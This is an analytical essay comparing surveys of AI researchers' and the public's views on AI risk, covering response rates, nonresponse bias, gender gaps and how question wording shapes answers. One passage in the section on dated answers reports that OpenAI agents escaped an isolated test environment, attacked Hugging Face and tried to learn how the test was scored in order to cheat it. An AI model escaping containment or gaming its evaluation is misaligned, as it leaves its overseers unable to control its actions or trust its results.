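Respondents were divided almost evenly over which pace of AI progress in the next five years would make them most optimistic.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than now | 38% | 34% |
| Current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |
| "Much slower" only (part of the row above) | 5% | 9% |

(The first three figures for 2024 add up to 97%, and Portfolio does not account for the rest.)

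The small lead for "faster" in 2023 had disappeared, but a four-point drop could easily be chance, since only some respondents saw the question. The rise in "much slower" is more interesting. The total share who wanted slower progress stayed about the same, so support for a moderate slowdown must have fallen from about 30% to 25%.

Many of the people who see a serious risk do not want a slowdown. Of every 100 respondents, 51 gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 34 preferred slower progress. Even if all 34 were among the 51, the other 17 saw a risk of that size and did not choose "slower". Some may doubt that delay would help. Others may have had different periods in mind, since the question about pace covers five years and the one about extinction usually has no time limit.

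Respondents agreed much more about safety research. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more or much more of it, compared with 70% in 2023. So at least 38% of respondents must want more safety research without preferring slower progress. This is not surprising, because more safety research need not disadvantage most AI researchers, while a slowdown could affect their own work.

A newer but much smaller survey found somewhat more support for slowing down. Nearly 40% of the 103 researchers Cybernews questioned in October 2026 thought development of the most advanced systems should slow, Playtech reports. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, puts the share who favoured slowing or stopping at more than half. With 103 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Cybernews also asked what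 should happen to frontier systems, while AI Impacts asked which pace for AI as a whole would make people most hopeful. The difference from 34% therefore isn't good evidence of a trend.

More respondents to the 2024 survey were seriously concerned about misuse of AI than about AI with badly set goals. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% said it of dangerous groups acquiring powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer than half said it of powerful AI with badly set goals (46%) or of AI causing a catastrophe (43%).

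These last two figures do not necessarily conflict with the 51% who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The general extinction question covers every route by which AI might cause such an outcome, including a virus that people made with its help, and has no thirty-year limit. A respondent could also consider false information more pressing because it is already happening.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

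Critics object that researchers who aren't worried about AI ignore the survey. This objection matters more for the 2024 round than for earlier ones because the response rate was lower.

The 10% response rate may reflect the number of people invited rather than how well AI Impacts ran the survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, whose median response rate was 26%. Surveys with longer invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and one sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%.

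But without assumptions about the people who did not reply, we can conclude very little from the survey about everyone AI Impacts invited. For example, if 1,000 people were invited, 100 replied, and 51 of those put the risk at 10% or more, the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the other 900 would have put it that high, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

Most of that range would require very strange patterns of reply, however. For the share among all 1,000 researchers to be 30%, 300 of them would have to be "worried", which here and in the table means they would put the risk at 10% or more. Only 51 of those 300 replied, so the other 249 would make up about 28% of the 900 who didn't reply. The response rate would then be 17% among the worried (51 of 300) and 7% among everyone else (49 of 700), making worried researchers about 2.4 times as likely to reply.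 The table repeats this calculation for other shares.

| Worried, among all invited | Worried, among non-respondents | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the rest | How many times as likely the worried were to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 8.5% | 12% | 0.7 |
| 51% | 51% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 39% | 13% | 8% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 28% | 17% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 17% | 26% | 6% | 4.2 |
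| 10% | 5% | 51% | 5% | 9.4 |

The argument about nonresponse is about which row is closest to the truth. Nobody has measured the last column directly, but there is some indirect evidence.

AI Impacts' demographic checks in 2023 found that women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, close to the 69% for highly cited researchers. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. These gaps had little effect on the risk estimates. Only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so even if the share who were worried differed by 20 points between women and men, weighting women's answers to match their share of invitations would change the overall result by less than one point. People who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher extinction estimates, so including them in proportion to their share of invitations would have made the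 overall results show slightly more worry.

The gaps also allow a rough estimate of how much worry might have affected who replied. If it had affected participation about as strongly as gender or having many citations did, worried people would have been about one and a half times as likely to reply as others, and the true share would be about 40%. But opinions about a subject could easily have a stronger influence than demographics on whether someone answers a survey about it, at least if they know what the subject is.

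AI Impacts' main reply is that most recipients don't know the survey asks about risk, because the invitations don't mention it. This was a good argument in 2023, when four of the six venues were new and many recipients had probably never heard of the survey. It is weaker for the 2024 round, because AI Impacts used the same six venues and many recipients must have been invited the year before. The extinction results had also been in the news between the two rounds, and the invitations linked to earlier surveys.

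Evidence on how many people recognised the organisers is limited. In the 2024 round, four respondents mentioned Katja Grace by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. More may have recognised her, since most people who recognise a name would not mention it. Grace also says that safety researchers are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a handful have written to check that colleagues with the same interest had received their invitations. She accepts that such people are probably more likely to take part, but there are few of them.

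In the 2024 round, AI Impacts also gave people who declined a link to briefly explain why, and 12 used it. Two of them gave some reasons connected with their opinions. They did not want the research to encourage calls to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of what one called "systemic problems". Opinions may also have influenced the other ten, since, as AI Impacts points out, someone who says she has no time might have found some if she had been more worried.

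Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, and says the effect would be small in any case. Suppose 10% did, and all of them would have put the risk below 10%. If the other non-respondents thought like the respondents, the share of all invitees who put the risk at 10% or more would fall from 51% to 46%. That change is small, as she says, but it would bring the median back down to 5%.

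In 2023, the median was 5% among respondents who had given little thought to very advanced AI, but we can't use this to estimate how many sceptics skipped the survey. Researchers who find the subject silly may also have given it little thought, and if they tend to ignore the survey, they will be missing from this group too.

If worried people are more likely to reply, one might expect the results to become more alarming as the response rate falls. Between 2016 and 2023 the rate fell from 21% to 15%, but the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. In the next round the rate fell again and the extinction estimates rose, as the critics would predict. Opinion may also have changed for other reasons over these eight years, so neither comparison is strong evidence about who chooses to reply.

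This evidence makes the bottom rows of the table hard to believe. For the true share to be 10%, half of all worried researchers would have had to answer an email that did not mention risk, while only one in twenty of the others did. A true share of 40% is much easier to believe, and 30% is conceivable. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a substantial minority of these authors see at least a 10% risk. The median author may see a lower risk, because the true share would be below half if worried people were just 5% more likely to reply than others (a response rate of 10.5% compared with 10%, say).

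AI Impacts could learn more without sending another 20,000 invitations. It has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to see what difference that makes. If it picked a few hundred non-respondents at random and persuaded 70% of them to answer, the possible range for everyone invited would narrow from 90 percentage points to about 27, plus a margin for sampling error. Müller and Bostrom tried something similar with little success.

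A cheaper check would compare people who replied at once with those who replied only at the third or fourth attempt. In 2022, AI Impacts' first messages drew replies from 8–9% of recipients, and repeated reminders raised this to about 17%. The late group probably has more in common with people who never reply than the early group does. If the late group were much less worried than the early one, that would support the critics.

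### The missing company researchers

Even if everyone invited had replied, the survey would have included too few researchers from frontier companies, because it does not invite people who have stopped publishing at the six venues.

Researchers whom AI Impacts doesn't reach may have different opinions from those it does. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical than frontier-company staff about explosive growth in AI's abilities. Company staff may also know more. Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a university researcher answering the survey may be judging AI by products that are less advanced than the systems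 a company researcher uses every day.

It is hard to guess whether including more company staff would raise or lower the risk estimates. Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly may find a loss of control easier to imagine. But company staff have money and careers at stake, and people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to do it. In the 2023 survey, respondents in industry and universities had the same 5% median, but this doesn't help much because "industry" included any company whose staff published at the six venues.

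The gap in responses from frontier-company staff probably matters little for claims about AI researchers in general. Suppose these staff make up 5% of all researchers and the 2024 sample contained none of them. Including them would raise the overall share who put the risk at 10% or more from 51% to 53% if they all gave such an estimate, and lower it to 48% if none did. But the gap nearly invalidates claims about what "the people building AI" believe, if that means the people who build the most powerful systems, because most of the respondents don't build them.

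The gap could also distort trends. If companies publish less each year, each survey will include fewer of their researchers, and the average answer could change even if no one changed their mind.

### Two-year-old answers

The results came out twenty-one months after the survey. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum for surveys from 2024 or 2025 because those he knew of were getting old (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). AI Impacts already had the survey responses by then, but in October it was still describing the results as "coming soon".

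When the results appeared, AI risk was in the news for other reasons, which made the survey easy to misread as a response to current events. That month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His figure is similar to the survey's median, but respondents to the general version were also counting permanent disempowerment, had no time limit, and had answered in 2024.

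The respondents answered in December 2024, before they could see what AI systems would do later. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it.

The average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, despite the release of ChatGPT and a wave of public warnings. Their estimates might be higher now, but we can't assume so. Researchers who see more capable systems may become more afraid of them, or may be reassured that nothing terrible has happened yet. We can't tell from the December 2024 answers which effect has been stronger since.

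## Pew and University College London: researchers compared with the public

In the summer and autumn of 2024, before AI Impacts ran its latest round, teams at Pew and University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers questions that pollsters had also put to the public. Both found that researchers expected far more benefits than the public did, but shared many of its worries. Neither team asked for the probability of extinction. The UCL team argued that such questions hide much of what researchers think. When it asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction.

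### How Pew found its experts

The Pew Research Center ran two surveys, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

Pew found its experts by listing people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Two of these, NeurIPS and AAAI, are also on AI Impacts' list. Pew also included FAccT and AIES, the ethics conferences that Margaret Mitchell had told Scientific American were missing from the AI Impacts survey. Many of the others were industry events, such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, where a speaker might use or sell AI without doing research on it. But two-thirds of respondents worked at colleges or universities, and 40% were students, so most were probably researchers of some kind.

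Pew identified 8,377 people and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Its first 600 invitations brought in very few completed surveys. It then waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation, and tested a $25 gift card on a random half of 400 people before offering it more widely. The final response rate was 12%, or about 13% of those with a known email address.

Pew's new invitation put more emphasis on why the topic mattered, whereas AI Impacts keeps its invitations vague. Pew's approach may have attracted more people with strong opinions about AI's effects on society, though it is hard to say whether they would have been hopeful or worried.

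Pew weighted its survey of the public by age, education, party and other characteristics to correct for an unbalanced sample. It could do this because official statistics and large reference surveys show how common each characteristic is. No such figures exist for AI experts, so Pew did not weight their answers, and it warns that the expert results represent only the people who responded.

Pew's public sample is more trustworthy than its expert sample despite a lower response rate, because Pew recruited the public from randomly chosen home addresses and could correct the sample's known imbalances. The public's response rate was only 3%, a quarter of the experts' rate, if you count everyone who refused to join Pew's panel or later dropped out of it.

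### More hopeful about benefits, similarly wary of some harms

Pew asked experts and the public whether AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Among experts, 56% said it would be very or somewhat positive, compared with 17% of the public.

| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on the United States over 20 years: positive | 56% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
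| Negative | 15% | 35% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Positive impact on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive impact on the news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Positive impact on elections | 11% | 9% |
| Major harm to humans is extremely or very likely | 20% | 35% |
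| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | 58% |

Pew's 56% is lower than the 68% who were net optimists in AI Impacts' survey, partly because Pew offered a middle option and "not sure". Among respondents who predicted either a positive or a negative impact, 79% of experts and about a third of the public predicted a positive one.

Differences in who the experts are explain only part of the gap. Of the experts who answered, 74% were men, 79% were under 45 and 50% were Asian. These groups are also more positive about AI in the general population, but even among Asian adults, the most positive of the three, the figure was only 31% (Pew counted English speakers only). Young Asian men might be more positive still, and education may matter too, since 86% of the experts had postgraduate degrees. But these differences seem unlikely to account for the experts' 56%.

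Experts also know more about AI than the public does, and they have more to gain from it. Three-quarters expected AI to benefit them personally, which is unsurprising because demand for their skills depends on it. These explanations for the gap are hard to separate, as they were for the NLP researchers who judged their own field. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier surveys that found a similar gap for other new technologies, such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology, with the public seeing higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did.

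But experts were at least as pessimistic as the public on some questions. On elections, 61% of experts expected AI to do harm, compared with 50% of the public. Similar shares of experts (70%) and the public (66%) were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. Experts were also nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%), perhaps because they expected more from self-driving vehicles. If career interests alone explained experts' optimism, we would expect them to play down these problems.

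Most experts (74%) thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, but only 22% thought it was that likely to make them happier.

The closest Pew came to asking about catastrophe was to ask whether AI would "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years. Among experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, and another 30% thought it somewhat likely. Pew did not define major harm, so some respondents might have had mass unemployment in mind and others war. The experts who thought major harm at least somewhat likely and those who expected a positive impact overall add up to 106% of the sample, so at least 6% must have been in both groups.

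### The gap between male and female experts

Male experts were much more optimistic than female ones.

| Impact on the United States over 20 years | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 19% | 36% | 34% | 32% |
| Negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| Not sure | 6% | 5% | 12% | 19% |

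Pew had answers from only about 210 women, so the figure of 36% has a margin of error of six or seven points, far too small to explain the 27-point gap. Men were also more likely to say they were more excited than concerned (53% compared with 30%) and to expect AI to benefit education (68% compared with 42%).

The overall 56% therefore mostly reflects men's views. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, the positive share would have been about 50%. If only one in ten had been women, as among the people AI Impacts invited in 2023, it would have been about 60%. That difference of about 10 points is larger than Pew's stated margin of error of 3.1 points, which covers only chance variation.

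The right figure depends on the purpose. Most AI researchers are men, so a mostly male sample is suitable for finding out what the field thinks. It is less suitable for treating experts as neutral judges of whether AI will be good for everyone, because their average judgement would change if more women joined the field. No plausible adjustment would close the gap with the public, though, because even female experts were more likely than men in the public to expect a positive impact, and three times as likely as women in the public.

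AI Impacts' sample is probably even more male than Pew's. If the 27-point gap between men and women also applied to AI Impacts' question about long-run outcomes, a sample that was half women would have had about 56% net optimists instead of 68%. This is only an illustration, since the questions differ and AI Impacts found mainly that women expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. But it shows that gender could matter more for claims about optimism than it seems to for AI Impacts' risk estimates.

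It is unclear why the gap between male and female experts is so wide. Men and women may work on different things. Pew's 21 conferences ranged from trade shows to meetings on fairness, but its published tables compare experts only by gender, age and employer, not by conference, so they can't show whether this explains the gap. Women may also pay more attention to who loses from AI. In Pew's survey, 69% of female experts said the designers of AI take account of Black adults' views "not too well" or "not at all well", compared with 48% of male experts. In the UCL survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as a main worry.

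Experts' expectations differed less by employer than by gender. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected a positive impact, compared with 55% at universities. The two groups differed more in their trust in companies. McClain and colleagues report that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts.

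### The UCL survey

The UCL team, from a department that studies science and its place in society, wanted to know how researchers saw AI's risks, who they thought was responsible for those risks, and whether they agreed with the public. It published its first results in March 2025 as the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, and the paper on researchers' worries a year later.

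The team collected 43,325 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The papers were posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories covering AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. The team picked 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors at random, invited them by email in June 2024 and sent two reminders. It did not pay participants.

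Anyone credited on one of these papers could be invited, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who apply it in other fields. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another fifth said it did somewhat. They worked in at least 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. Like Pew's experts, they were mostly men (81%) and mostly in universities or research organisations (77%).

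O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. The team analysed the answers of 4,260, or 4.3%, apparently because the rest had not ticked "yes" on a consent form.

AI Impacts contrasts the UCL survey's 4% response rate with the 15% for its own 2023 survey, but this overstates the difference. The rates are 5.3% and 14% if we count only people who reached the end, and AI Impacts had also removed email addresses that did not work, which raises its rate. The UCL rate is still clearly lower, and AI Impacts is right that the UCL team made less effort to limit or measure nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection occurred.

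### Benefits, risks and the public

The UCL team asked researchers whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and compared their answers with those from a 2023 survey of British adults by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or equal risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
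| Neither answer | 4% | 15% |

The 87% combines the 54% of researchers who saw more benefits than risks with the 33% who thought the two roughly equal. One could instead add the 33% to the 9% who saw more risks, and report that 42% of researchers think the risks at least equal the benefits. The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. The British public was about three times as likely as researchers to see more risks than benefits, and nearly four times as likely not to choose any of these answers.

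The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from all over the world and answered about a year later than the British public. The team found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere. A change in British opinion between 2023 and 2024 could still account for part of the gap, but Pew surveyed both groups in the United States within a few months of each other and found a gap at least as large.

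Like Pew, the UCL team found that researchers and the public disagreed mainly about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. (Only 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so some of the 36% were probably unsure about AI in general.) Researchers and the public had the same top three choices from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. According to Tech Brew, 77% of researchers chose disinformation, 65% chose use of personal data and 59% chose cybercrime. The public's next most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact between people.

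Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which grouped people by how they rated both risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

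The UCL team also concludes that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people slightly removed from a technology are more certain about it than those who work on it. The comparison with the public can't support this, because the public is further from the technology than researchers are, yet less enthusiastic and more often unsure. To test the idea, the team would have needed answers from people only slightly removed from AI, such as investors and executives who promote it without building it.

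### "As quickly as possible"

Four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, 29% agreed, and the rest took no side.

Some of the 40% who disagreed may not have wanted to slow down. A researcher who is happy with the current pace should also disagree with "as quickly as possible", because developers could presumably go faster. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% the current pace. If UCL's respondents had held the same views and taken the statement literally, about 63% would have disagreed. Fewer did, perhaps because the neutral option was easy to choose. The 29% of UCL's respondents who agreed are easier to compare with the 34% in AI Impacts' survey who preferred faster progress, and the two figures are fairly close.

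Opinions about how fast AI should be developed varied with beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team did not define. About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want fast development and to see more benefits than risks. They were also more likely to name existential risk or keeping AI under control as a main worry (5% compared with 1%), while 10% of those who doubted AGI named hype. Believing that AGI is coming therefore seems to go with both more hope and more fear, though the hopeful and the fearful may be different people.

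### How 3% came to name existential risk

The 3% comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote a response.

To count the answers, the UCL team sorted them into categories, called codes. It first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 codes, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. The team coded all the answers by hand and gave each up to three codes, so the percentages add up to about 137%.

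The codes below include the four most common and the ones closest to the fears behind AI Impacts' extinction questions.

| Code | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI to human values) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
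| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%. But coders could have put an answer such as "we will lose control of machines smarter than us" under alignment and control, advanced AI or existential risk. AI Impacts' question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 3.4% is too narrow to compare with it. The share who mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI or disempowerment is somewhere between 4%, if the codes overlapped as much as possible, and 10.4%, if no answer had more than one of them.

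In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey's main coder acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes, and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. The paper does not report that a second person coded the same answers independently, which would be a useful check because the team had a view on the matter. O'Donovan and colleagues note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, but their paper presents the 3% as a corrective to that focus.

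Different coding would not have made rogue AI the leading worry, though. The team also split worries about how people use AI into several codes. Four of these (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) together covered nearly 25% of answers, more than twice the highest possible total for the four codes about advanced AI.

Some of the answers about use may also concern extreme outcomes, because "malicious use" is a possible cause of the result that "existential risk" describes. A researcher who fears that terrorists will design a plague with AI might write "bad actors". Karanam says that few of those who mentioned misuse gave a specific example, so nobody can tell how many had something like this in mind. One of them, however, wrote that machines going rogue were not the problem.

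### Do probability questions create the concern they measure?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters with special access to the truth. The question also reveals little about how varied or uncertain their views are, and it doesn't suit respondents who think about AI's risks in other ways.

Headlines that report only "5%" hide the variety of researchers' views more than the question does. Individual answers to AI Impacts' extinction questions ranged from 0% to well over half, and AI Impacts published them. A stronger criticism is that the questions accept only a number. Someone who thinks extinction is a distraction from surveillance can enter 0%, but that doesn't express the objection.

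Thomas Dietterich made a more serious complaint to Scientific American, that the wording itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. If he is right, probability questions partly create the concern they are meant to measure. The UCL paper doesn't make that claim, but its results seem to support him, since few researchers mentioned extinction when answering an open question that didn't suggest it.

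Such an effect is possible, especially among researchers who had no number in mind until the survey asked for one. AI Impacts' 2023 survey offers a way to test this. About half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Anyone with the published answers could compare their extinction estimates with those of the other half. If the first group's estimates were much lower, the charge would look more plausible. The test would be imperfect because everyone eventually saw an extinction question.

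The same criticism applies to the UCL question. It is worded as if something about AI worries the respondent, and only 1.4% of those who answered wrote that nothing did. A researcher without any real worries might have typed "misinformation" because the question seemed to require an answer. The 542 people who left the box empty may include others who weren't worried, but some were probably just tired of typing.

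### A top worry is not a probability

Even if both questions worked perfectly, the answers would not have to agree, because one measures priorities and the other measures probabilities.

A researcher could name misinformation as her biggest worry about AI and still think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She might choose misinformation because it is already happening and has fooled people she knows, and because she is almost certain that AI will fill the next few elections with false stories, while extinction would probably be decades away. In the UCL survey she would be among the 97% who did not name existential risk, and in the AI Impacts survey she would be among the half who put it at 10% or more.

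Her colleague thinks the chance of extinction is only 1%, but finds the thought so terrible that he names it as his main worry. So the person who names extinction is the one who thinks it less likely. Similarly, a man of 60 might say his bad back worries him most, while agreeing with his doctor that he has a 10% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years.

The 3% figure for existential risk is therefore compatible with almost any median probability. Suppose the UCL sample had held the same views as the AI Impacts sample, with 51% putting the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, as in December 2024. Even if everyone who named existential risk were among that 51%, more than nine in ten of the 51% would have named something else. If all four codes about advanced AI are counted, about eight in ten would still have named something else.

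AI Impacts' results suggest that many researchers think this way. In the December 2024 round, 83% of those asked thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for AI causing a catastrophe. If the people who saw each question were typical of the whole sample, at least 34% of respondents both had this level of concern about false information and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more (83% plus 51%, minus 100%). The two surveys largely agree about researchers' priorities.

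Karanam's answer to whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat, "Our survey suggests not", therefore goes too far. The survey suggests only that the threat is seldom their greatest concern. The 3% also doesn't justify the UCL paper's advice that policymakers should work on present risks "rather than speculating" about future ones. Governments prepare for pandemics, for example, even in years when few doctors would name one as their main worry.

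Still, the UCL result should make us a little less confident in the probabilities. A 10% chance of all eight billion people dying amounts to 800 million deaths on average, far more than almost anyone expects from misinformation. If half of researchers firmly believed in a risk of that size and ranked dangers by expected harm, many more than 3% should have named it. Part of the explanation is that AI Impacts' figure includes disempowerment, which people might survive. People also tend to worry about what is near and familiar. But some respondents may have given the 10% only because they were asked for a number, without it affecting how they otherwise think about AI. We can't tell from the UCL answers how common this is.

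An open question also records only a respondent's top answer, so the UCL results don't distinguish a researcher whose second-greatest fear is extinction from one who considers it science fiction. A probability question doesn't measure how much people care about the outcome or whether they think anyone should act on it. Pew's question about a positive or negative impact doesn't capture beliefs about unlikely disasters, because someone who sees a small chance of catastrophe can still answer "very positive".

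A survey could ask the same people both kinds of question, beginning with UCL's open question, before mentioning any particular danger, and ending with the probability of extinction. Comparing the answers would show what the people who put that probability at 10% worry about most, and whether those who name extinction unprompted give much higher numbers than everyone else.

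## Small surveys, specialist groups and signed statements

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median conference author gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power. Smaller surveys asked similar questions of people with a closer interest in the subject and found much higher medians, 25% among leaders in the field of existential risk and around 50% in the audience for a book talk at Harvard.

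### People who came because of the risk

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. The organisers surveyed attendees in February, before the meeting, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nobody answered less than 5%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

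Safety specialists could be expected to give a high median, but their disagreement is more surprising. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, although they work on the same problem and know the same arguments.

The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought that a future without humans in charge might not be bad. So even in this group, an answer of 25% doesn't always mean a 25% chance of disaster.

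The Harvard audience had selected itself in a different way. In March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares and the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, surveyed the audience before and after the talk, and 89 people answered both times, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median answer before the talk was already in the 40–60% band. Only eight of the 89 were academics or other university researchers, in any subject, and 13 were retired.

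| Group | Why these people | Number | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Had published at one of six venues | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, at any time | 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Organisers saw them as leaders on existential risk | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause, by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Came to a talk on AI and extinction | 89 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

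The 272 experts who estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2030 were specialists too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) admitted people with at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

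The team used the Delphi method, in which panel members see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. After three rounds, the panel's average estimate for 18 of 24 kinds of risk was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that companies and governments took no extra precautions. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

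These percentages are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was low. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after finding that some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Panel members also rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so the estimate for cyberattacks and weapons came from people who had chosen to specialise in those dangers and who may worry about them more than other AI risk experts do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually concerned. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the panel "272 researchers", which readers could take to mean a cross-section of the field.

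The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came closer to asking whether AI is worth the risk when it surveyed national security professionals, including former under-secretaries and retired senior officers. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. AI Impacts' questions don't compare the risk people expect with the risk they would accept. These respondents know more about security than about how AI works, but someone could ask AI researchers the same question.

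### Company researchers and academics

Where researchers work may matter as well as what they specialise in. In 2025, Severin Field and two colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. They found seven through papers on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits.

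Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is a poor guide to how common the view is, because the interviewers had looked for people already writing or thinking about the subject. One of the doctoral students doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

The disagreement within the group is more useful. Most frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear path from current methods to AI that can do AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Participants gave several explanations. Company researchers said they had seen from the inside how fast AI was improving and had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some participants said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies. Sceptics said companies have a reason to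 exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Another explanation was that academics may lose funding or look like crackpots if they talk about runaway AI.

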